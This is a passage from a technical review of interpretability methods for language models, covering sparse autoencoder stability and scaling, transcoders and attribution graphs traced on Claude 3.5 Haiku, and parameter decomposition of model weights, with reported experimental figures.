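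Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents represent it. The number of features captured then grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents, if α is smaller than β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents yield only five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features because so many of the latents represented a single manifold.

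Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features. When they trained autoencoders on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions with constant feature strength, β was about 0.05, which is low enough to be worrying. But when strength varied, as it probably does in language models, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold fires on a wider arc when the feature is strong, so it also fires outside its own tile. Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical directions, but the team found few of these in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

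### The same data, different latents

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different features, which suggests that they don't recover a single true set. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder pattern and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30 per cent of latents were shared in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent in dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run.

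The unshared latents were harder to label on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the other run had no similar latent. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many interpretable latents that another seed would find.

A larger study suggests that the missing latents matter less than their number implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but on a small model and with a looser test that compared only decoder directions. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

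| Type | Average L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 autoencoder was the most repeatable and the least accurate. Longer training made TopK's latents more stable, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

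To measure what unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Their individual directions differed between runs but spanned largely the same subspace. This would be expected if each run found the same plane but different axes within it, and an artificial dataset built that way gave the same pattern. Bhalla and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. Neither explanation covers every unstable latent, but both are reasons to compare groups of latents across runs instead of single ones.

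### No single right size

Changing the size of the dictionary raises the same problem. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller parts). They tested completeness by stitching, or inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates something already there, and the researchers have to remove its counterpart.

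Both kinds of latent appeared in eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and in two for Gemma 2 2B. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary half its size had nothing similar. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete.

The team tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller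 dictionaries, as expected if larger dictionaries merge concepts.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for a latent. A readable decomposition also doesn't show that the model computes with those parts. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that a large enough dictionary would produce one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

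### What the proposed repairs fix

Each repair addresses only some of these losses, and the measured gains below come from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries are meant to reduce splitting and absorption, but some absorption remains. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained nested dictionaries while replacing 30 per cent of the input tokens with "...", which often separated words that usually occur together. At an L0 of 20, this raised the score on an absorption test, where higher is better, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 160, the scores were already above 97 without masking, which fits the idea that absorption comes from pressure to use few latents. Google DeepMind also used nested training for Gemma Scope 2, which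 shows that the method works on models of up to 27 billion parameters but doesn't show how much absorption it prevents there.

Bhalla and colleagues keep the existing dictionary and look for groups of latents that together represent a manifold. They fit an Ising model, a tool from physics, to the record of which latents fire on which inputs. The model identifies pairs that fire together more or less often than their connections to other latents would predict. Grouping latents this way recovered known curves in artificial data and helped identify curves in language models. This makes fragmented features easier to interpret, but the latents that tile them are still unavailable for other features.

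Other designs use the order of the text, which a standard dictionary ignores because it treats every token separately. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one that encourages latents to change smoothly over a passage, and another that separates new information from what could be predicted from the context. These could recover patterns that span several tokens. Other work cited in the survey trains on specially selected text and changes the loss to give rare concepts more weight, so that fewer of them lack latents.

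To reduce seed dependence more directly, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. They showed this only for GPT-2, and the method requires several complete training runs before training the new dictionary.

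Engels and colleagues also tried per-input sparse coding on Gemma 2 9B, using the existing dictionaries and the same number of active latents. This slower search, which Bricken and colleagues had decided against, reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main source of that error.

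## From latents to mechanisms: transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one layer, but not how the model computed it. Suppose the latents "Texas" and "capital" are active before an MLP block, and the latent "Austin" is active after it. The block contains thousands of neurons, each applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum over the residual stream. Say one neuron computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are the strengths of "Texas" and "capital". When both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either latent reduces the output to 0, so each seems responsible for the entire output. When "Texas" is 1 and "capital" is 0, the output is already 0, so removing "Texas" changes nothing. The influence of "Texas" on "Austin" therefore depends on which other latents are active, and no single weight describes it.

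### Replacing the MLP block

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the block itself. Its encoder reads the block's input x, and its decoder predicts the block's output y:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, much as for a sparse autoencoder. In the example, the transcoder could learn one latent whose pattern is u + v, whose bias is −1, and whose direction is "Austin". The nonlinear step now happens inside that latent, and the only step before it is a sum to which "Texas" and "capital" each contribute exactly 1.

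This gives every pair of latents in different layers a fixed weight. If latent s writes the direction d_s and a later latent t reads the pattern e_t, the weight is

V = d_s · e_t

With V = 0.5 and s at strength 4, s adds 2 to the sum that determines t, whatever the other latents are doing. (This ignores normalisation, which rescales the stream, and any route through attention.)

Many of these weights are meaningless, although in principle they describe how the latents interact on every text. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so nearly every pair overlaps a little, including pairs that never fire together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that most later work builds on, found that many of the largest weights of a latent for naming games led to latents with no clear connection to games. Weighting each link by how strongly the two latents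 fire together removed much of this noise. But this weighting also hides inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another off never fires alongside it. Most researchers therefore trace one prompt at a time, so they only have to consider the latents active on that prompt.

### Latents that span layers

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that when every layer has its own transcoder, each transcoder tends to learn its own version of a feature that persists through the model, making one step of the computation look like several.

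Crosscoders were an early remedy. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them as a variant of sparse autoencoders with a single set of latents for many layers:

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ + b_enc)

x̂^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ f + b_dec^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. Each latent reads from all the layers and writes to each one through a separate decoder direction. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 ICML paper, casts doubt on whether the latents really span layers. It found that one or two layers effectively determine when a typical latent fires, even though its decoder directions are spread evenly over all the layers.

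A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

Ameisen and colleagues trained all the layers together to minimise

Σ_ℓ ‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ^ℓ‖ aᵢ^ℓ)

where dᵢ^ℓ strings together all the directions that latent i of layer ℓ writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong latent costs hardly more than a moderately strong one, and the penalty comes closer to counting active latents than L1 does.

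Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter explanations. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in layer 1. This is easier to read, but the original model may go through those steps, with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforcing each other along the way. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) presents a toy model in which this kind of shortcut hides the true computation.

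### Building an attribution graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used an attribution graph to find out. An attribution graph shows which latents influenced other latents and the output on a single prompt.

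Attribution graphs start from a replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP block and attention is unchanged. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the match rate would be higher on ordinary text. Still, the replacement model differed from the original too often on the tested prompts to be used directly in its place.

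The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for the one prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt and record its normalisation divisors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. They hold these values fixed in the local model and add the transcoder's reconstruction error back as a constant at every layer and token. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but this isn't evidence for the explanation because the added constants guarantee the match.

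With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between one latent and the next is linear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this fact to trace circuits without approximating any nonlinear function. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t is

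A(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^(ℓ→t) e_t

where a_s is the strength of s, and the sum covers every layer to which s writes before t reads. J is the Jacobian of the frozen model from that layer, at the position of s, to the layer and position of t. It includes every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns, but none through other latents. The edges into t add up to the value that the JumpReLU threshold then acts on, so the graph accounts for that value completely. One backward pass per node is enough to compute all its incoming edges.

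Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If "Dallas" then supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" 0.4 of the input to the output, this path has strength 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. With the rescaled edges in a matrix Â, the total over paths of every length is

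B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

Hundreds of nodes can remain, and many have nearly the same function. One of the "Texas" latents in the Dallas graph fires on text about the state's laws and government, a detail that doesn't matter for this prompt. The researchers group such latents by hand into "supernodes" because large dictionaries split concepts finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. They also tried several automatic grouping methods, but none worked in every case. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* has since grouped latents in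 Gemma 2 2B by how they respond to sets of related prompts, with some success on two circuits about capitals. Its author had low confidence that the method would carry over to long reasoning.

The finished graph for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which joins with "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". It also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both the two-step route and the direct one.

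All this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on the original model. When the researchers set the "Dallas" latents to a negative multiple of their usual strength, the "Texas" latents weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" latents taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

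The method guarantees some of this agreement. During an intervention, the researchers keep attention fixed and hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects in those layers have to match the graph. Effects in later layers are better evidence, especially the effect on the answer. Researchers also often have to push latents well below zero to change an answer, probably because the latents they selected cover only part of the mechanism. Still, the swap is hard to explain unless Haiku uses something like "Texas" to reach "Austin".

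### How often the graphs help

In another study, Haiku had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before writing any of the second line, it activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at that point made it write a different line that ended in "habit". The team found such planning latents in about half the poems it examined. When Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one set of paths that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing those for a final 9 changed it to 91, although the same logic would give 92.

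These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, by their estimate, they had explained only a small fraction of the mechanism. When a graph does work, an experienced reader can identify the main parts in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting the checks. The team warned against relying on the method for safety audits, because finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

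Other groups soon reproduced the method on small open models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used it on GPT-2, and the open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets anyone compute a graph and run interventions on it. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from five organisations, reported that the graphs were generally sensible but lacked some pieces and included parts that no one could interpret. The behaviours researchers could study in such small models were also less interesting than Haiku's.

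### Why the cost climbs with depth

In a model with L layers, a cross-layer latent in the first layer has L decoder directions, one in the second has L − 1, and so on. The transcoder therefore needs L(L + 1)/2 blocks of decoder weights. For 80 layers, that is 3,240 blocks, compared with 80 for separate transcoders.

For the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 65,536 latents per layer, the encoders and decoders would have about 1.8 trillion parameters, 21 times as many as separate transcoders would. Training them on 400 million tokens would take about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁰ for separate transcoders, not counting those needed to run the model. Memory may be the harder problem, since the parameters and the values the training algorithm stores for them would take up about 28 terabytes.

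This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer latents in total. Ameisen and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed separate transcoders given the same training compute. Sparse kernels also help more here than with ordinary dictionaries, because they can skip inactive latents in the decoder, which holds most of the weights. The team estimated that training without such kernels would take 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B, with the larger run using 2.5 times as many latents and three times as many tokens.

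These are the published results for trained cross-layer transcoders. The teams used different data and slightly different measures of error, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Parameters | Latents, all layers | Active per token | Training tokens | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Undisclosed | 10 million | 88 | 3 billion | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | 30 million | 235 | 16 billion | 21.7% |
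| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 1 million | Under 100 | 0.3 billion | 20–30% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 billion | 1.2 million | 360 | 3.2 billion | 27.1% |

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report the Llama run in *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for training these transcoders. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, which a university group can afford. Storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the files cut the saved activations from about 20 terabytes to 4.

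For the Qwen model, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the transcoder's 360 strongest latents across all 36 layers, where ordinary TopK would keep 10 in each layer. It ranked latents by their activation times the length of their full decoder vector. After training, layer 16, where reconstruction was hardest, had about 14 active latents per token, and the last layer had fewer than one. The change reduced unexplained variance only slightly, from 27.6 to 27.1 per cent. JumpReLU left 32.2 per cent unexplained with more latents active, and 41 per cent of its dictionary was dead. Fixing the number of active latents also made it easy to skip the inactive ones, so each training step ran 2.9 times as fast.

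Zhuo and colleagues also scored the graphs on completeness and replacement. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that never passes through an error node. On 100 prompts, completeness was 0.90 but the replacement score was only 0.62. The replacement score is lower because losses to error nodes compound along a path. If 90 per cent of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, only 59 per cent avoids them over five steps.

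Reconstruction improves slowly as dictionaries grow. In these experiments, unexplained variance was proportional to the number of latents raised to the power −0.16, so halving it would take about 76 times as many latents. At the Qwen model's width of 4,096, the transcoder has about 94 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the model, and the team said limited compute had kept them from going further.

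*The Circuits Research Landscape* tested several designs that need less computation on GPT-2, with mixed results. Adding a linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output reduced reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score. Sharing decoder weights between layers saved computation, but worked no better than using separate transcoders with the same number of parameters unless the linear connection was also added. Separate transcoders did worse than cross-layer ones, though not dramatically, and are much easier to train on deep models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes separate transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, whereas the Qwen model appears to be the largest open model with a full cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues expected even graphs made of raw neurons to be useful, which fits later evidence that many transcoder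 latents match single neurons.

### Tracing only what fine-tuning changed

Researchers can also save work by explaining only the difference between two models. A crosscoder can help identify this difference if it reads activations from both models, since a latent that writes to only one of them should represent something the other lacks. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these exclusive latents tend to fire often and for several unrelated reasons, which makes them hard to interpret.

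The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues target the difference directly. In each layer of the fine-tuned model, they replace the MLP block with

MLP_base(x) + T(x)

where MLP_base is the block from before fine-tuning and T is a sparse transcoder. Only T is trainable, so its latents have to account for what fine-tuning changed in the MLP blocks.

Hu and colleagues traced why their 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to reason at length before answering, so often writes "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning. In one case the model had just found the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and "Wait" was still its most likely next token. The attribution graph contained latents that promote words of hesitation and others that respond to the formatting of the prompt. It contained no important link from the "70" and no adapter latents that seemed to check the answer. The researchers identified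 5,623 hesitation and formatting latents, about 2.5 per cent of the adapter. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth.

The fine-tuned part of the model thus seems to produce hesitation largely without checking. But the graph does not explain the original MLP blocks, which may well do some checking. The adapter also uses the fine-tuned model's attention, so the graph does not show how fine-tuning changed attention.

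### What the graphs leave out

Attention is the largest gap in all these graphs. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to the letter B in front of the right answer but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

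The missing explanation has a simple form. Before normalisation, an attention head scores the link between tokens i and j as x_iᵀ M x_j, where M is a fixed matrix. Writing both activations as sums of latents turns this into

Σ_p Σ_q f_p(x_i) f_q(x_j) (d_pᵀ M d_q)

so each pair of latents, one from each token, makes its own contribution. With a hundred active latents at each token, that is 10,000 contributions for one head and one pair of tokens, and several heads may share the work. The research group OpenMOSS has instead replaced attention with sparse, more readable units as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, offers graphs with these extra nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the ones people mostly use.

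The graph also leaves out inactive latents, although their inactivity can affect the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default, and latents for familiar names switch them off. The graph for its correct answer about which sport Michael Jordan plays therefore omits the "can't answer" latents. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at latents active on either prompt. This method works only if the researcher can think of a suitable prompt for comparison.

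A graph also explains only a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. *The Circuits Research Landscape* warns that transcoders can break up the geometry that a general method relies on. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, while the graphs show latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

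Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at any error node that matters. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Larger dictionaries should shrink the errors, but training the transcoders to match the model's final output may not. When the five organisations tried this training on GPT-2, the replacement model's predictions moved much closer to the original model's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

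## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are trained on activations, so their latents reflect the text used to produce those activations as well as the model. The weights are the same for every text, and they determine how each layer transforms its input. Researchers who decompose the weights therefore hope to describe the mechanism itself, including attention, which transcoders leave out.

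Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that a transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP block it imitates. It is usually much wider, so it can compute things that the block cannot. By contrast, any selection of parts from the model's own weights still runs in the model's architecture.

Text remains necessary in practice, because the weights alone don't show which parts the model uses on which inputs.

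### A sum of simple parts

The aim is to write each weight matrix W as a sum

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It takes the dot product of the activation with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Researchers require that the parts add up to the original weights, that each part be simple, and that the model need only a few of them on any one input.

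A small example shows why the last demand matters. Suppose a matrix stores two capitals. It reads the perpendicular directions f (France) and j (Japan) and writes the perpendicular directions p (Paris) and t (Tokyo), all of length 1. Then

W = p fᵀ + t jᵀ = ½(p + t)(f + j)ᵀ + ½(p − t)(f − j)ᵀ

Both sums are exact and have two rank-one terms, and singular value decomposition gives no basis for choosing between them. But only the sum with one term per country lets the model use one term at a time. If the activation is f, the Tokyo term outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the result. In the other sum, removing either term leaves Paris mixed with Tokyo.

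### Finding the parts that an input needs

A paper that Sharkey discusses on AXRP introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in early 2025. Each component was a full set of weights, as large as the network. The method ran the network once and used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then ran the network again with only the k most important components, and training made the two outputs agree.

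Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give three reasons why this method was impractical. Storing a thousand components took a thousand times the memory of the network. The method used gradients to estimate what would happen if a component were missing, and these estimates are often poor. It also worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

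Their replacement uses rank-one subcomponents, each confined to one matrix, which researchers can later group into larger components. For every subcomponent, a small network predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 (removable on this input) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can end up at any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises any change this makes to the model's output, any gap between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, and high values of g. The penalty on g pushes every importance down until removing the subcomponent would damage the output.

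Setting the unneeded parts to random strengths is a much harder test than removing them all at once. Two subcomponents might cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one changes the output. A decomposition could also pass the easier test by having a separate made-up component for each training text that produces the right output on its own. Under random strengths, thousands of the other made-up components would be partly switched on and would ruin that output.

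The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models tested, including two that had been too difficult for its predecessor. On language models, however, random sampling seldom finds the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary that uses gradient ascent to find the strengths of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that change the output most. They train the decomposition against both these strengths and random ones.

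They also added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important. A subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens incurs a larger penalty than two combined that are each important on a quarter. This favors splitting a subcomponent that serves two unrelated purposes.

An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. In superposition, each unused mechanism adds a little interference, and these effects mostly cancel, but an adversary could remove only the negative ones and let the positive ones add up. For evaluation, the team therefore makes the adversary use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic flaws. It is still unclear how much robustness is enough.

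### A whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only its embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed alive. On average, the model needed 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent, at each token position.

They tested the result by running the model with different selections of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

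| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A score of 8 to 27 per cent for a whole model looks respectable, since the dictionary for GPT-4 scored about 10 per cent on a similar measure while replacing only one layer. The team warns that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute equally well.

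The adversarial results are weaker. The divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, by which point the output bore no resemblance to the original. Some combinations of "unneeded" subcomponents are therefore still essential, and the team wants more robustness.

The weight decomposition was compared mainly with transcoders. With all four MLP blocks replaced, it lost less accuracy than conventionally trained transcoders at the same sparsity. Transcoders trained on the model's final output could do better than the weight decomposition, but only under the conditions they were trained for. Changing whether each layer received clean or already altered activations raised their loss 3 to 20 times as much as the weight decomposition's, which barely changed.

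The method regularly used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents across an eightfold range of capacity, so adding capacity did not make it split them. In contrast, the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The results still depended on the random seed. The best matches between two runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for both reading and writing directions, compared with 0.81 for the decoder directions of conventional single-layer transcoders.

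Decomposing the weights helps most clearly with attention. Each attention head scores pairs of tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, and decomposing both turns the score into a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. In the second layer, one such pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, which an analysis of one head at a time would mostly have missed. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query subcomponents changed little.

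A small circuit can also be misleading, as in this example from the same model. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.55. A graph of 14 subcomponents reproduced this prediction when all the others were absent, but failed completely when an adversary could set the others' strengths. A graph that withstood the adversary needed 162 subcomponents to make the same prediction two tokens earlier, after "u".

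### Decomposing for one purpose

Decomposing all of a model's weights is unnecessary if a researcher cares about only one behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights the model uses on a chosen set of texts and leaves the rest in a catch-all component. An adversary can weaken this component on the chosen texts, so the subcomponents must account for the model's computation there without relying on it. The component stays on for ordinary text, which discourages the subcomponents from interfering with the model's computation on that text.

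They extracted the part of the same four-layer model that handles CSS, the language that styles web pages, using about 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition. The 1,638 extracted subcomponents roughly reproduced the model's predictions on CSS but failed on every other language tested.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorised the Python conventions "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised for such swaps, so their success is good evidence that these subcomponents store the associations. Short memorised phrases are an easy case, though, and knowledge of the world is probably harder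 to isolate.

### Learning from each matrix's own output

Other researchers have reached larger models by relaxing the demands. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that many decompositions fit a weight matrix and that activations can help choose among them. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, assumes that each weight component belongs with one activation feature. A single sparse encoder decides which features are present and switches on the matching components. Training asks the features to reconstruct the residual stream and the components to reconstruct the matrix's output:

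ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. Nothing requires the components to add up to the original weights or to survive random removal.

They compared the new method with adversarial decomposition and with a transcoder adapted to a single matrix. In the test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five passages, four of which activated the same component, so chance is 20 per cent. On one attention matrix of Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 57 per cent of the time for the new method, 60 for the transcoder and 22 for adversarial decomposition. On one MLP matrix of Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 62, 29 and 20, in the same order.

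Cao and colleagues attribute the failure of adversarial decomposition to its reliance on the model's final output, which is a distant signal in a deep network. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because adding their local training signal raised the method's scores only to 24 and 25 per cent. They also trained the method on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original work, and its inventors say that several settings need careful tuning for each model.

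The team also deleted components from the real weights to change chosen features. On Qwen3-8B, these edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, but the chosen feature still accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total change in features, much the same as with the transcoder. A method that doesn't have to match the original weights is close to a transcoder, as the team acknowledges by deriving one as a special case. The argument that weights are the mechanism itself is therefore much weaker for such a method.

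*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a useful unit has few connections. It approximates the weight matrix W by a product AB in which most entries of both matrices are zero. Each unit between A and B reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. All units run on every input, and a unit need not have a single meaning. The method chooses A and B to reproduce W's output on a small sample of activations, with a cap on the number of nonzero entries. A variant fits the weights directly, without data.

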